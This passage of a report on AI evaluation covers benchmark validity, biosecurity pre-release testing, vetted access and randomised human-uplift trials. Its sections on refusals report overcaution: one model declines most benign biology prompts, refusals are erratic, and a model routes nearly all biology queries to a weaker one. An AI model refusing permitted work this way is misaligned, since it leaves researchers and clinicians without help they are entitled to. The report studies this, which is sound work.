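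Comparing benchmarks can reveal some of these problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Before the physics audit, GPT-5.6 Sol came last of three models on PHYBench but first on PRISM-Physics. After correction, it came first on both. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a disagreement like this is a good reason to inspect the graders. Agreement is weaker evidence that the benchmarks are sound, because two benchmarks can share the same flaw.

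Bean and colleagues also recommend studying models' errors. If a physics test is valid, most wrong answers should come from mistakes in physics. After correcting the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still usually got wrong. In one, it correctly calculated the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used a rule that applies only if the fragments land at the same time.

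High scores on the corrected benchmarks don't show that a model can do physics research. Ansari and colleagues also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents, which didn't fully solve any of them.

### Checking both high and low scores

A test score may understate or overstate a model's ability, so specialists should review a random sample of accepted answers as well as rejected ones. If the auditors had checked 60 of the 252 accepted answers at random and found no mistakes, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them were wrong. That would have increased the number of questions they reviewed by about a quarter.

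Reviewers should work out their own answer before they see the model's answer or the answer key, because a wrong but plausible derivation can persuade them. The auditors of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt were asked to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. It also helps to review problems before publication, as OpenAI did when it had outside experts check most of GeneBench-Pro.

Testers can check a grader without running a model. They can give it correct answers written in several equivalent forms, which would have exposed the fault behind the rope-tension score. They should also give it nearly correct answers, such as one with the wrong sign or a missing condition, to see whether it accepts mistakes.

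None of these checks reveals whether a model has memorised the answers. To find out, testers need new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because the models had been trained on the original questions. When a model scores lower on new questions, testers also have to check the new answer key, because errors in it would lower the score too.

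## Pre-release assessments of hazardous biological expertise

Developers use some biology tests to decide who may use a model and what it may answer, because the same skill can help a medical researcher or someone planning an attack. Biologists call work that could serve either purpose dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of a live vaccine, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen it protects against. It also warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

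Evaluators test a model with its safeguards off to learn how much help it could give if every protection failed, and with them on to learn what an ordinary user would get. The two results can differ widely.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a fixed set of difficult virology questions that use images as well as text. The questions draw on research and hands-on laboratory work, but the model does no experiments.

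The expert baseline is 21.6%, on questions that are meant to be hard. It doesn't measure how often virologists make the right decisions in their own laboratories, where they can ask a colleague or repeat an experiment. A model that scores far above the baseline is correctly answering many questions that people with doctorates in the subject get wrong.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes the most recent results. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, received the model from OpenAI on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The versions it tested shared one underlying model but had different safeguards, and one had no biological safeguards.

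The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, nearly three times the expert baseline. It scored about the same on a revised edition that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the result. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored about three points lower on both editions. The gain is small, since versions of GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from about 59% to 62% on the VCT.

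On the other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological capability. The model did well as an agent. It had to rebuild published AI tools for biology using only the scientific papers, and some of its versions outperformed the originals.

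These knowledge scores exclude questions the model refused. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, its corrected score is 60%, although a user would have received only 36 correct answers. The corrected score is the better guide to what the model knows, and so to the danger if its safeguards fail. It is still an estimate, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. In an August 2026 assessment of another model, SecureBio found that frequent refusals limited what it could conclude from one of its agent tests.

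Outsiders can't check all of this, because SecureBio withholds material that could be dangerous. Butler and colleagues objected that private reviews of DNA laboratories only move trust from one body to another. The same is true here, though the reason for secrecy is much stronger. Under SecureBio's published principles, developers can't redact unfavourable findings, and SecureBio discloses whether its own redactions affect its conclusions.

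### Testing refusals in both directions

A high knowledge score doesn't show how a model will respond to a dangerous request, so evaluators have to test refusals separately. They need one score for how often the model refuses hazardous questions and another for how often it answers legitimate ones, because a model that refused every biology question would block all the hazardous ones but be useless to a hospital.

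SecureBio's refusal benchmark, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. For general users, a model should refuse prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics, as well as prompts on risky research that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss. It should answer the rest, which are harmless or close to the boundary.

The table combines results from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

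| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | 66% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 left nearly two-thirds of the benign prompts unanswered in October. The share of everyday biology questions left unanswered was probably lower, since the benign set includes prompts chosen to be near the boundary.

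Developers can reduce one kind of error, refusing benign prompts or answering hazardous ones, without increasing the other. Opus 5.5 answered far more benign prompts after a week and still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of hazardous prompts to refusing 74%, without refusing more benign ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the trade-off is "real but bounded".

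However, models that refuse more of the tasks designed to probe for misuse also tend to refuse more routine tasks. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, found a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates. LatchBio takes this as a sign that safeguards react more to the wording of a request than to its risk. That is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because some developers are more cautious about biology in general.

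A model can learn in training to refuse requests, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems, can detect and block requests or answers. Evaluators test these two safeguards separately because a developer may switch off the classifiers for trusted customers. An early test version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused far less than its predecessors when its classifiers were off, and OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio reported this.

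Developers also adjust safeguards after release, often without changing the model's name. A public-health laboratory that tried Opus 5.5 in late October would have been using a noticeably different system a week later, and could not have learned of the change from results published at launch.

### What refusals cost researchers

Even an accurate classifier will block mostly harmless requests, because hazardous ones are rare. Suppose ten in every million biology questions are hazardous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 5% of the rest. It will stop about ten hazardous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. A developer may still think it worthwhile to block so many legitimate users if a single miss could contribute to a catastrophe.

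Anthropic was even more cautious with Claude Fable 5. At launch, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate biologists, but argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model's release by weeks or months.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

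Researchers have complained that the refusals are erratic as well as frequent. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) describe a week in which Claude Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A k-mer is a stretch of DNA k letters long, and introductory courses teach the term.

The pair then asked several models to explain a method of preparing patient samples for sequencing. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the open-weight models' answers at between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

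One question marked by one person can't establish which model is best. It does show how easily a researcher can put a refused question to another model, since all the answers together cost less than $5. If open-weight models answered hazardous questions just as readily, one company's refusals would offer much less protection, but Constantinides and Quick didn't test whether they do.

### Vetted access

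Developers have mainly responded to these complaints by relaxing the safeguards for people whose work they have checked. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting less restricted access.

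OpenAI has also built GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a model that can gather evidence, suggest hypotheses and plan experiments. Applicants for access must be doing legitimate scientific research, according to OpenAI's *Request access*, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a paid subscription is not enough. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*.

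Anthropic instead offers one model with two levels of safeguards. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model for vetted users. Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in life-sciences access to Mythos-class models when its *Expanding support for scientists* appeared in August 2026.

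Buyers need to know which version a test score belongs to. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports almost identical scores for the two versions on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. On a protein-design test, it gives only the Mythos score, 85.1%, because Fable's safeguards intervene, so a laboratory with ordinary access can't expect that result. By default, Anthropic keeps the data of vetted Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could be a problem for a body that holds patient or police records.

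Vetting checks who is asking, but a qualified person can still ask for something dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A scientific job alone is therefore weak evidence of safe use, and developers have to keep monitoring approved users. Vetting may also exclude small, legitimate laboratories that can't meet the developers' administrative requirements.

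Developers can also restrict access for some users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk.

### Whether high scores mean real danger

Anthropic believes the danger is already serious. It concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a capable model could speed up. The announcement contains no test results to support the uplift claim.

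A model that scores 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) may be able to answer questions that most specialists get wrong. If so, a lack of expert advice is less of an obstacle to an attacker than it used to be. But the attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written test does not measure.

Anthropic's view of its Mythos 5 model, as reported in *Behold Mythos!*, was more guarded. The company did not think the model could substitute for human expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons, and found it "difficult to say" whether someone with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it to develop such weapons. This is compatible with a claim of significant uplift, because a model can greatly help a skilled person without being able to replace one.

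Some of the evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is more reassuring. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to obtain sensitive information from a version without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, like those of an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. The experts judged the model weak at this task because it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, according to the safety document OpenAI published with the model (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

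The exercise is limited evidence because it was confidential and judged by two people, and more skilful prompting might have produced a different result. It also tested a different ability from the one the VCT measures. A model that is poor at inventing threats can still help someone who already has a plan and needs a technical question answered.

OpenAI also published an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. Turner quotes the company as saying that it has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift on this test, so readers cannot tell from a reported score how worried to be.

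Without such thresholds, developers have sometimes acted on suspicion. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help someone cause harm. This policy is defensible when the possible harm is very large, because conclusive evidence might come only from an actual attack. However, it means a "high capability" label can reflect a developer's caution as much as any measured effect. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people working with and without a model, as one laboratory trial has done with novices.

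## Controlled trials of people working with models

A benchmark tests a model's answers to complete questions. In ordinary use, a person has to decide what to ask, supply the facts, judge the reply and act on it, and any of these steps can go wrong. A randomised trial measures the result of the whole process. Researchers randomly assign some people to do a task with a model and the rest to do it without one, using ordinary resources such as the internet. The difference in how well the two groups do is called the model's uplift.

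Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. If the most motivated students in a class were the first to try a chatbot, they would probably get better marks than the others even if the chatbot was useless. The group without the model also provides a baseline. If people get 60% of their decisions right with a chatbot but could have got 60% right with a search engine, the chatbot has not improved their accuracy.

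### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They had eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks, chosen because they require skills that matter to biosecurity. Participants received objectives but no instructions for meeting them.

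Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain a poor result. The staff who marked the work did not know which group it came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

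The trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from roughly 7% to 12%.

The model group did better on most of the other results. On one task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This second comparison is less reliable because attendance was determined after the groups were formed, and the models could have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also divided four of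 the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to an AI model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, and a threefold increase is unlikely.

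This was much less than most specialists had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% success for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. At the time, the best models outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and a forecaster who relied on such scores would have greatly overestimated how often participants would succeed.

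Part of the explanation may be that novices can't always tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. Some also hardly used the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. However, on the one task with enough successes to check, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

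### Plans that failed before the bench

When the results came out, some readers thought they confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, define this as skill and insight that are hard to write down or teach because they come from experience. Other readers thought the models of mid-2025 had given poor advice.

In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that bears on this dispute. They re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on one core task. This task begins with a planning step that needs only a computer, in which participants must choose the right materials and a suitable method. It was also the only one of the five on which the model group's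 success rate was no higher than the internet group's.

The original coding overstated how well people had planned. It counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as having asked for the right ones. But many of those 56 had asked for several things, only some of which were right, and according to their notebooks they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded everyone by what they used in their last attempt.

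| Stage | People in the model group | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 48 never reached the bench with a workable plan. Of the 29 who did, 12 (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, the rate was 12 of 56 (21%), which made the hands-on work look about twice as hard as it may have been.

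If practical skill was the main obstacle, most of those 48 people would have failed at the bench anyway, and newer models would produce many more good plans but few more successes. If poor advice was the main obstacle, success should rise steeply as the advice improves. At a 41% success rate, about 32 of 77 people with workable plans would succeed, instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan with a mediocre model may also have been the more careful workers.

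Both readings have some support. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, which better planning advice would not have prevented. But 55% of the internet group completed a task that specialists had expected to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that a novice can pick up basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

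Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 conversations, and that they cope better with badly written questions. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but not that novices would follow it. The counts in the table cover only people who had a model. If just as many people in the internet group started lab work with a bad plan, the models neither improved planning nor made it worse.

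A repeat of the trial with current models could distinguish between the two readings if it recorded both the share of people who begin lab work with a workable plan and the share of those who then succeed. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who had seen the 2025 results but not the later reanalysis, expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. The reanalysis is a reason to think that forecast is too low.

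Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, which suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Yet many of the failures in Active Site's laboratory came from a digital step. Anyone relying on a broad division between computer work and bench work would miss that a person skilled at the bench can still fail because a model chose the wrong materials.

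### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial led from the University of Oxford, found an even wider gap between how well models do alone and how well people do with their help. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two descriptions of a medical problem. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

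The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever method they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
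| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, at 47% according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

The table shows two separate drops in performance. Models almost always named a relevant condition when given the full description, but they did so in only about two-thirds of conversations with participants. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described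 the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model had answered, when participants listed a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

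Neither of the simpler tests in common use would have predicted this result. The team gave the models medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The team also replaced the participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated users could easily miss the problem.

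Current models may ask for missing symptoms more often, which would reduce the first loss, but only another trial could show whether people then make better decisions. A later study tested the medical advice of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect normal use, because the product is designed for follow-up questions and added context. Participants in the Oxford trial could send as many messages as they liked, so its results are a reason to doubt that follow-up questions are enough. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health, called for a controlled trial before companies release tools that make medical decisions (Advisory Board, 2026).

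Researchers also know little about whether people act on a chatbot's advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that the evidence comes largely from what people say they intend to do.

### Officers with drafted reports

In an early trial in police work, *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon that drafts a written report from an officer's body-camera audio. They measured how long 85 people in the patrol division of one medium-sized department took to write reports and found that Draft One did not make them faster.

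The department was in Manchester, New Hampshire. According to Techdirt, editing the drafts took up much of the time officers might have saved. They removed irrelevant material, corrected mistakes and added important missing facts. Many of them still thought the tool had made them quicker. A department that relied on a staff survey would have wrongly concluded that the tool saved time, at least on the average report.

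Departments that had used Draft One without a controlled trial had given much more favourable figures. For example, Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with the tool and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED. Such a comparison can mislead if officers use the tool mainly for short, simple reports that are quick to write anyway. Random assignment prevents this. But the result of a trial in one department may not hold elsewhere, and a newer model might produce drafts that need less correction. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, later used Draft One for three months and also saved no significant time, because officers had to review the drafts. EFF reports that the department did not keep the tool.

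A newer study, also co-written by Adams, looked at the reports themselves. According to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted by Draft One. The officers did no better than chance at identifying those 20. They also rated each report's accuracy, but a supervisor who wasn't at the scene can judge only whether an account is plausible and consistent, so a fluent draft that misquotes a witness could easily pass. Researchers would have to compare each report with the recording to find such errors.

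### Rare harms, long use and newer models

Even a well-run trial is usually too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a drafting tool invents a serious detail, such as a threat that nobody made, in one report in 5,000. A trial covering 1,000 reports would have an 18% chance of including even one such report, while a police force that files 50,000 reports a year would produce about ten a year. Trials may also miss harms that occur only when people face real consequences. Nobody in the Oxford trial was ill, and people who are frightened or in pain may describe their symptoms differently and be more or less likely to follow advice.

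Trials also end before people settle into habits of using models. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using models and then eight weeks of practice. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without came to think that models would have helped them more. Over a year, people might learn to ask better questions, or they might equally stop checking the answers, which would be a serious problem in a job where most answers are right. A trial that gives each person two medical scenarios can't show either effect.

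Models change faster than researchers can test them, and this is the hardest limitation to avoid. GPT-5 became available to Active Site's participants on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial finished, so they did most of their work with older models. One of the trial's leaders, in an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted four new leading models released during the trial. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The same leader warns that trials may understate what a model can do in the real world, partly because participants are slow to learn how to use it and other companies later build tools that make it more useful.

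It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmark tests are still a good guide. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. In the meantime, developers would release new models on benchmark evidence and tighten the safeguards if a trial later found more uplift than expected. They can do this only while they control access to the model, so a trial that finds a problem six months after release would be too late to tighten safeguards on a model that anyone can download.

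## Why a score in one domain may not hold in another

A public body that relies on a test result is making a short argument, even if it never writes it down:

1. The model did well on the test tasks.
2. The new tasks resemble the test tasks in every way that affects how well the model does.
3. So the model will do well on the new tasks.

Expert audits like the one in physics check premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to check because a shared subject is a poor guide to whether two tasks need the same ability. Estimating a couple's risk of having an affected child and separating the contributors to a crime-scene sample both use DNA and statistics, but a model can be good at the first and poor at the second. How people use a model also matters, as the Oxford trial of medical advice found. Even if a test has good construct validity, premise 2 is false when the new job needs a different ability.

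### When the mix of tasks changes

Premise 2 can fail even if the new job contains only kinds of task that were in the test, because they may occur in different proportions. Suppose a model is right on 95% of routine cases and 50% of rare ones. If 10% of the test cases are rare, its expected score is 90.5%. If a crime laboratory then handles simple samples in its usual way and gives the model only the difficult ones, so that 60% of the model's cases are rare, the expected score falls to 68%.

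The change in the mix of cases can also reverse a ranking. A second model that is right on 85% of routine cases and 80% of rare ones would score 84.5% in the test, below the first model. In the laboratory it would score 82%, far above the first. The two models score the same when a quarter of the cases are rare.

A buyer who knows the score for each kind of case can redo this calculation for its own workload. But many test reports give only the overall score, and a score for rare cases is usually based on very few cases. If the test had 200 cases, only 20 were rare. Ten right out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, so even if the 95% for routine cases is exact, the laboratory's forecast of 68% could be off by 14 points in either direction. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory's rare cases are like the test's rare cases, which is premise 2 applied to rare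 cases alone.

### Two forensic problems out of 129

A respected benchmark may contain little on a particular use. For example, of the 129 problems in Li and Ho's GeneBench-Pro, 11 are on clinical variant interpretation, ten are on cancer genomics and only two are on forensic genetics.

Two of the 129 problems involve forensic DNA analysis. One is about separating the contributors to a DNA mixture. The other involves a very small amount of DNA from relatives, who are hard to tell apart because they share so many variants. The second problem uses single-letter variants, whereas crime laboratories usually compare repeated stretches of DNA, so at most one of the 129 problems uses the kind of data found in most casework.

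GPT-5.6 Sol's overall pass rate was 28.7%. If it failed both forensic problems on every attempt, it must have averaged 29.2% on the other 127 problems. If it solved both every time, it must have averaged 27.6% on the others. The overall score cannot distinguish these two cases, and its margin of error is several times larger than the difference between them. A separate forensic score would be only slightly more informative, because ten attempts at each problem would show how consistent the model is on those two problems but almost nothing about how it would perform on the next mixture that arrives at the laboratory.

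Even a benchmark that covers many fields may omit the one where a model will be used. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, law and cybersecurity. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which built it, chose the fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable and deliberately left out government.

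### The same problems in different software

The best evidence about which differences matter comes from comparisons that change only one thing. *QuanBench+* (Slim, Hamieh and colleagues, 2026) sets models the same 42 quantum programming tasks in three software packages, Qiskit, Cirq and PennyLane. All three can describe the same quantum circuits, but their commands differ.

Gemini 3 Pro got the highest first-attempt scores in Qiskit (59.5%, 25 tasks) and Cirq (54.8%, 23 tasks). The best score in PennyLane was GPT-5.1's 42.9% (18 tasks). Gemini 3 Pro therefore solved at least seven fewer tasks in PennyLane than in Qiskit, although the physics was the same. Nearly every other model also did best in Qiskit and worst in PennyLane. Slim and colleagues conclude that the models still rely heavily on familiarity with a particular package.

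The earlier benchmark that supplied the tasks, *QuanBench* (2025), used only Qiskit and warned that results might differ in the other two packages. Its scores would have overstated performance on quantum programming in general. ORBIT-Q had found a similar effect, but there the package with the best results was the testers' own, whereas Slim and colleagues had no package of their own in the comparison.

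Each model then had up to five chances to repair a failed program. The best scores rose to 83.3% in Qiskit, 76.2% in Cirq and 66.7% in PennyLane, and most of the remaining errors were reasoning mistakes. These higher scores apply only where the model can find out that its program has failed. If the program crashes, the model can use the error message. If it runs but gives a wrong answer, the benchmark can compare that answer with a reference solution, but a researcher working on a new problem has no such solution.

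The pass mark may not suit every user either. Quantum programs give probabilities, so the benchmark measures how far the model's probabilities Q are from the reference probabilities P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

An answer passes if D is below 0.05. If the correct circuit gives 0 and 1 equally often, a circuit that gives them 60% and 40% of the time has a D of about 0.02 (using natural logarithms) and passes, while a 70–30 split has a D of about 0.09 and fails. Slim and colleagues set the limit by running the reference programs repeatedly to see how much their results varied. The limit reasonably allows for random variation, but a laboratory that needs an even split to within 1% would need a much stricter one.

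The exact gaps may not be reliable, because forty-two tasks is a small set, the models date from late 2025, and translating a task can make it slightly harder. Packages also change, and a model that has learned an old version may write commands that no longer work, which affects users as well as testers. A model that reads the output of one DNA-mixture program correctly may do worse with a rival program or a later version of the same one.

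### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness can alter a score even more than changing the software package. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

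| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning setting makes a difference of 24 points in the standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that the lower settings were just as good, and a customer with a plainer harness would have got worse results. The lower settings may not save money either. In the standard harness, the medium setting cost nearly twice as much as the maximum because the model needed more moves to finish each game.

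*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that it scored 70.3% in the standard harness. The choice of harness therefore changed the score by about 30 points, while the newer model scored about eight points higher than its predecessor in the standard harness.

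OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI has an interest in the harness that gives higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with the later models confirm that the difference is large.

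The standard harness runs every developer's model under the same conditions, so its score is useful for comparing models. The adapter's score better indicates what a customer can get with OpenAI's recommended settings. A police force might use neither setup. If its case-management software starts a fresh conversation for every request, the model could lose track of a long case file much as it loses track of a long game. The force would need to test the model in its own software to find out.

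### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Many buyers compare models by a single index that combines many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the top two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level. In November 2026, Epoch also compared six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

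In the previous round, in October, the two models' predecessors each met 65% of the marking criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, consider this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement.

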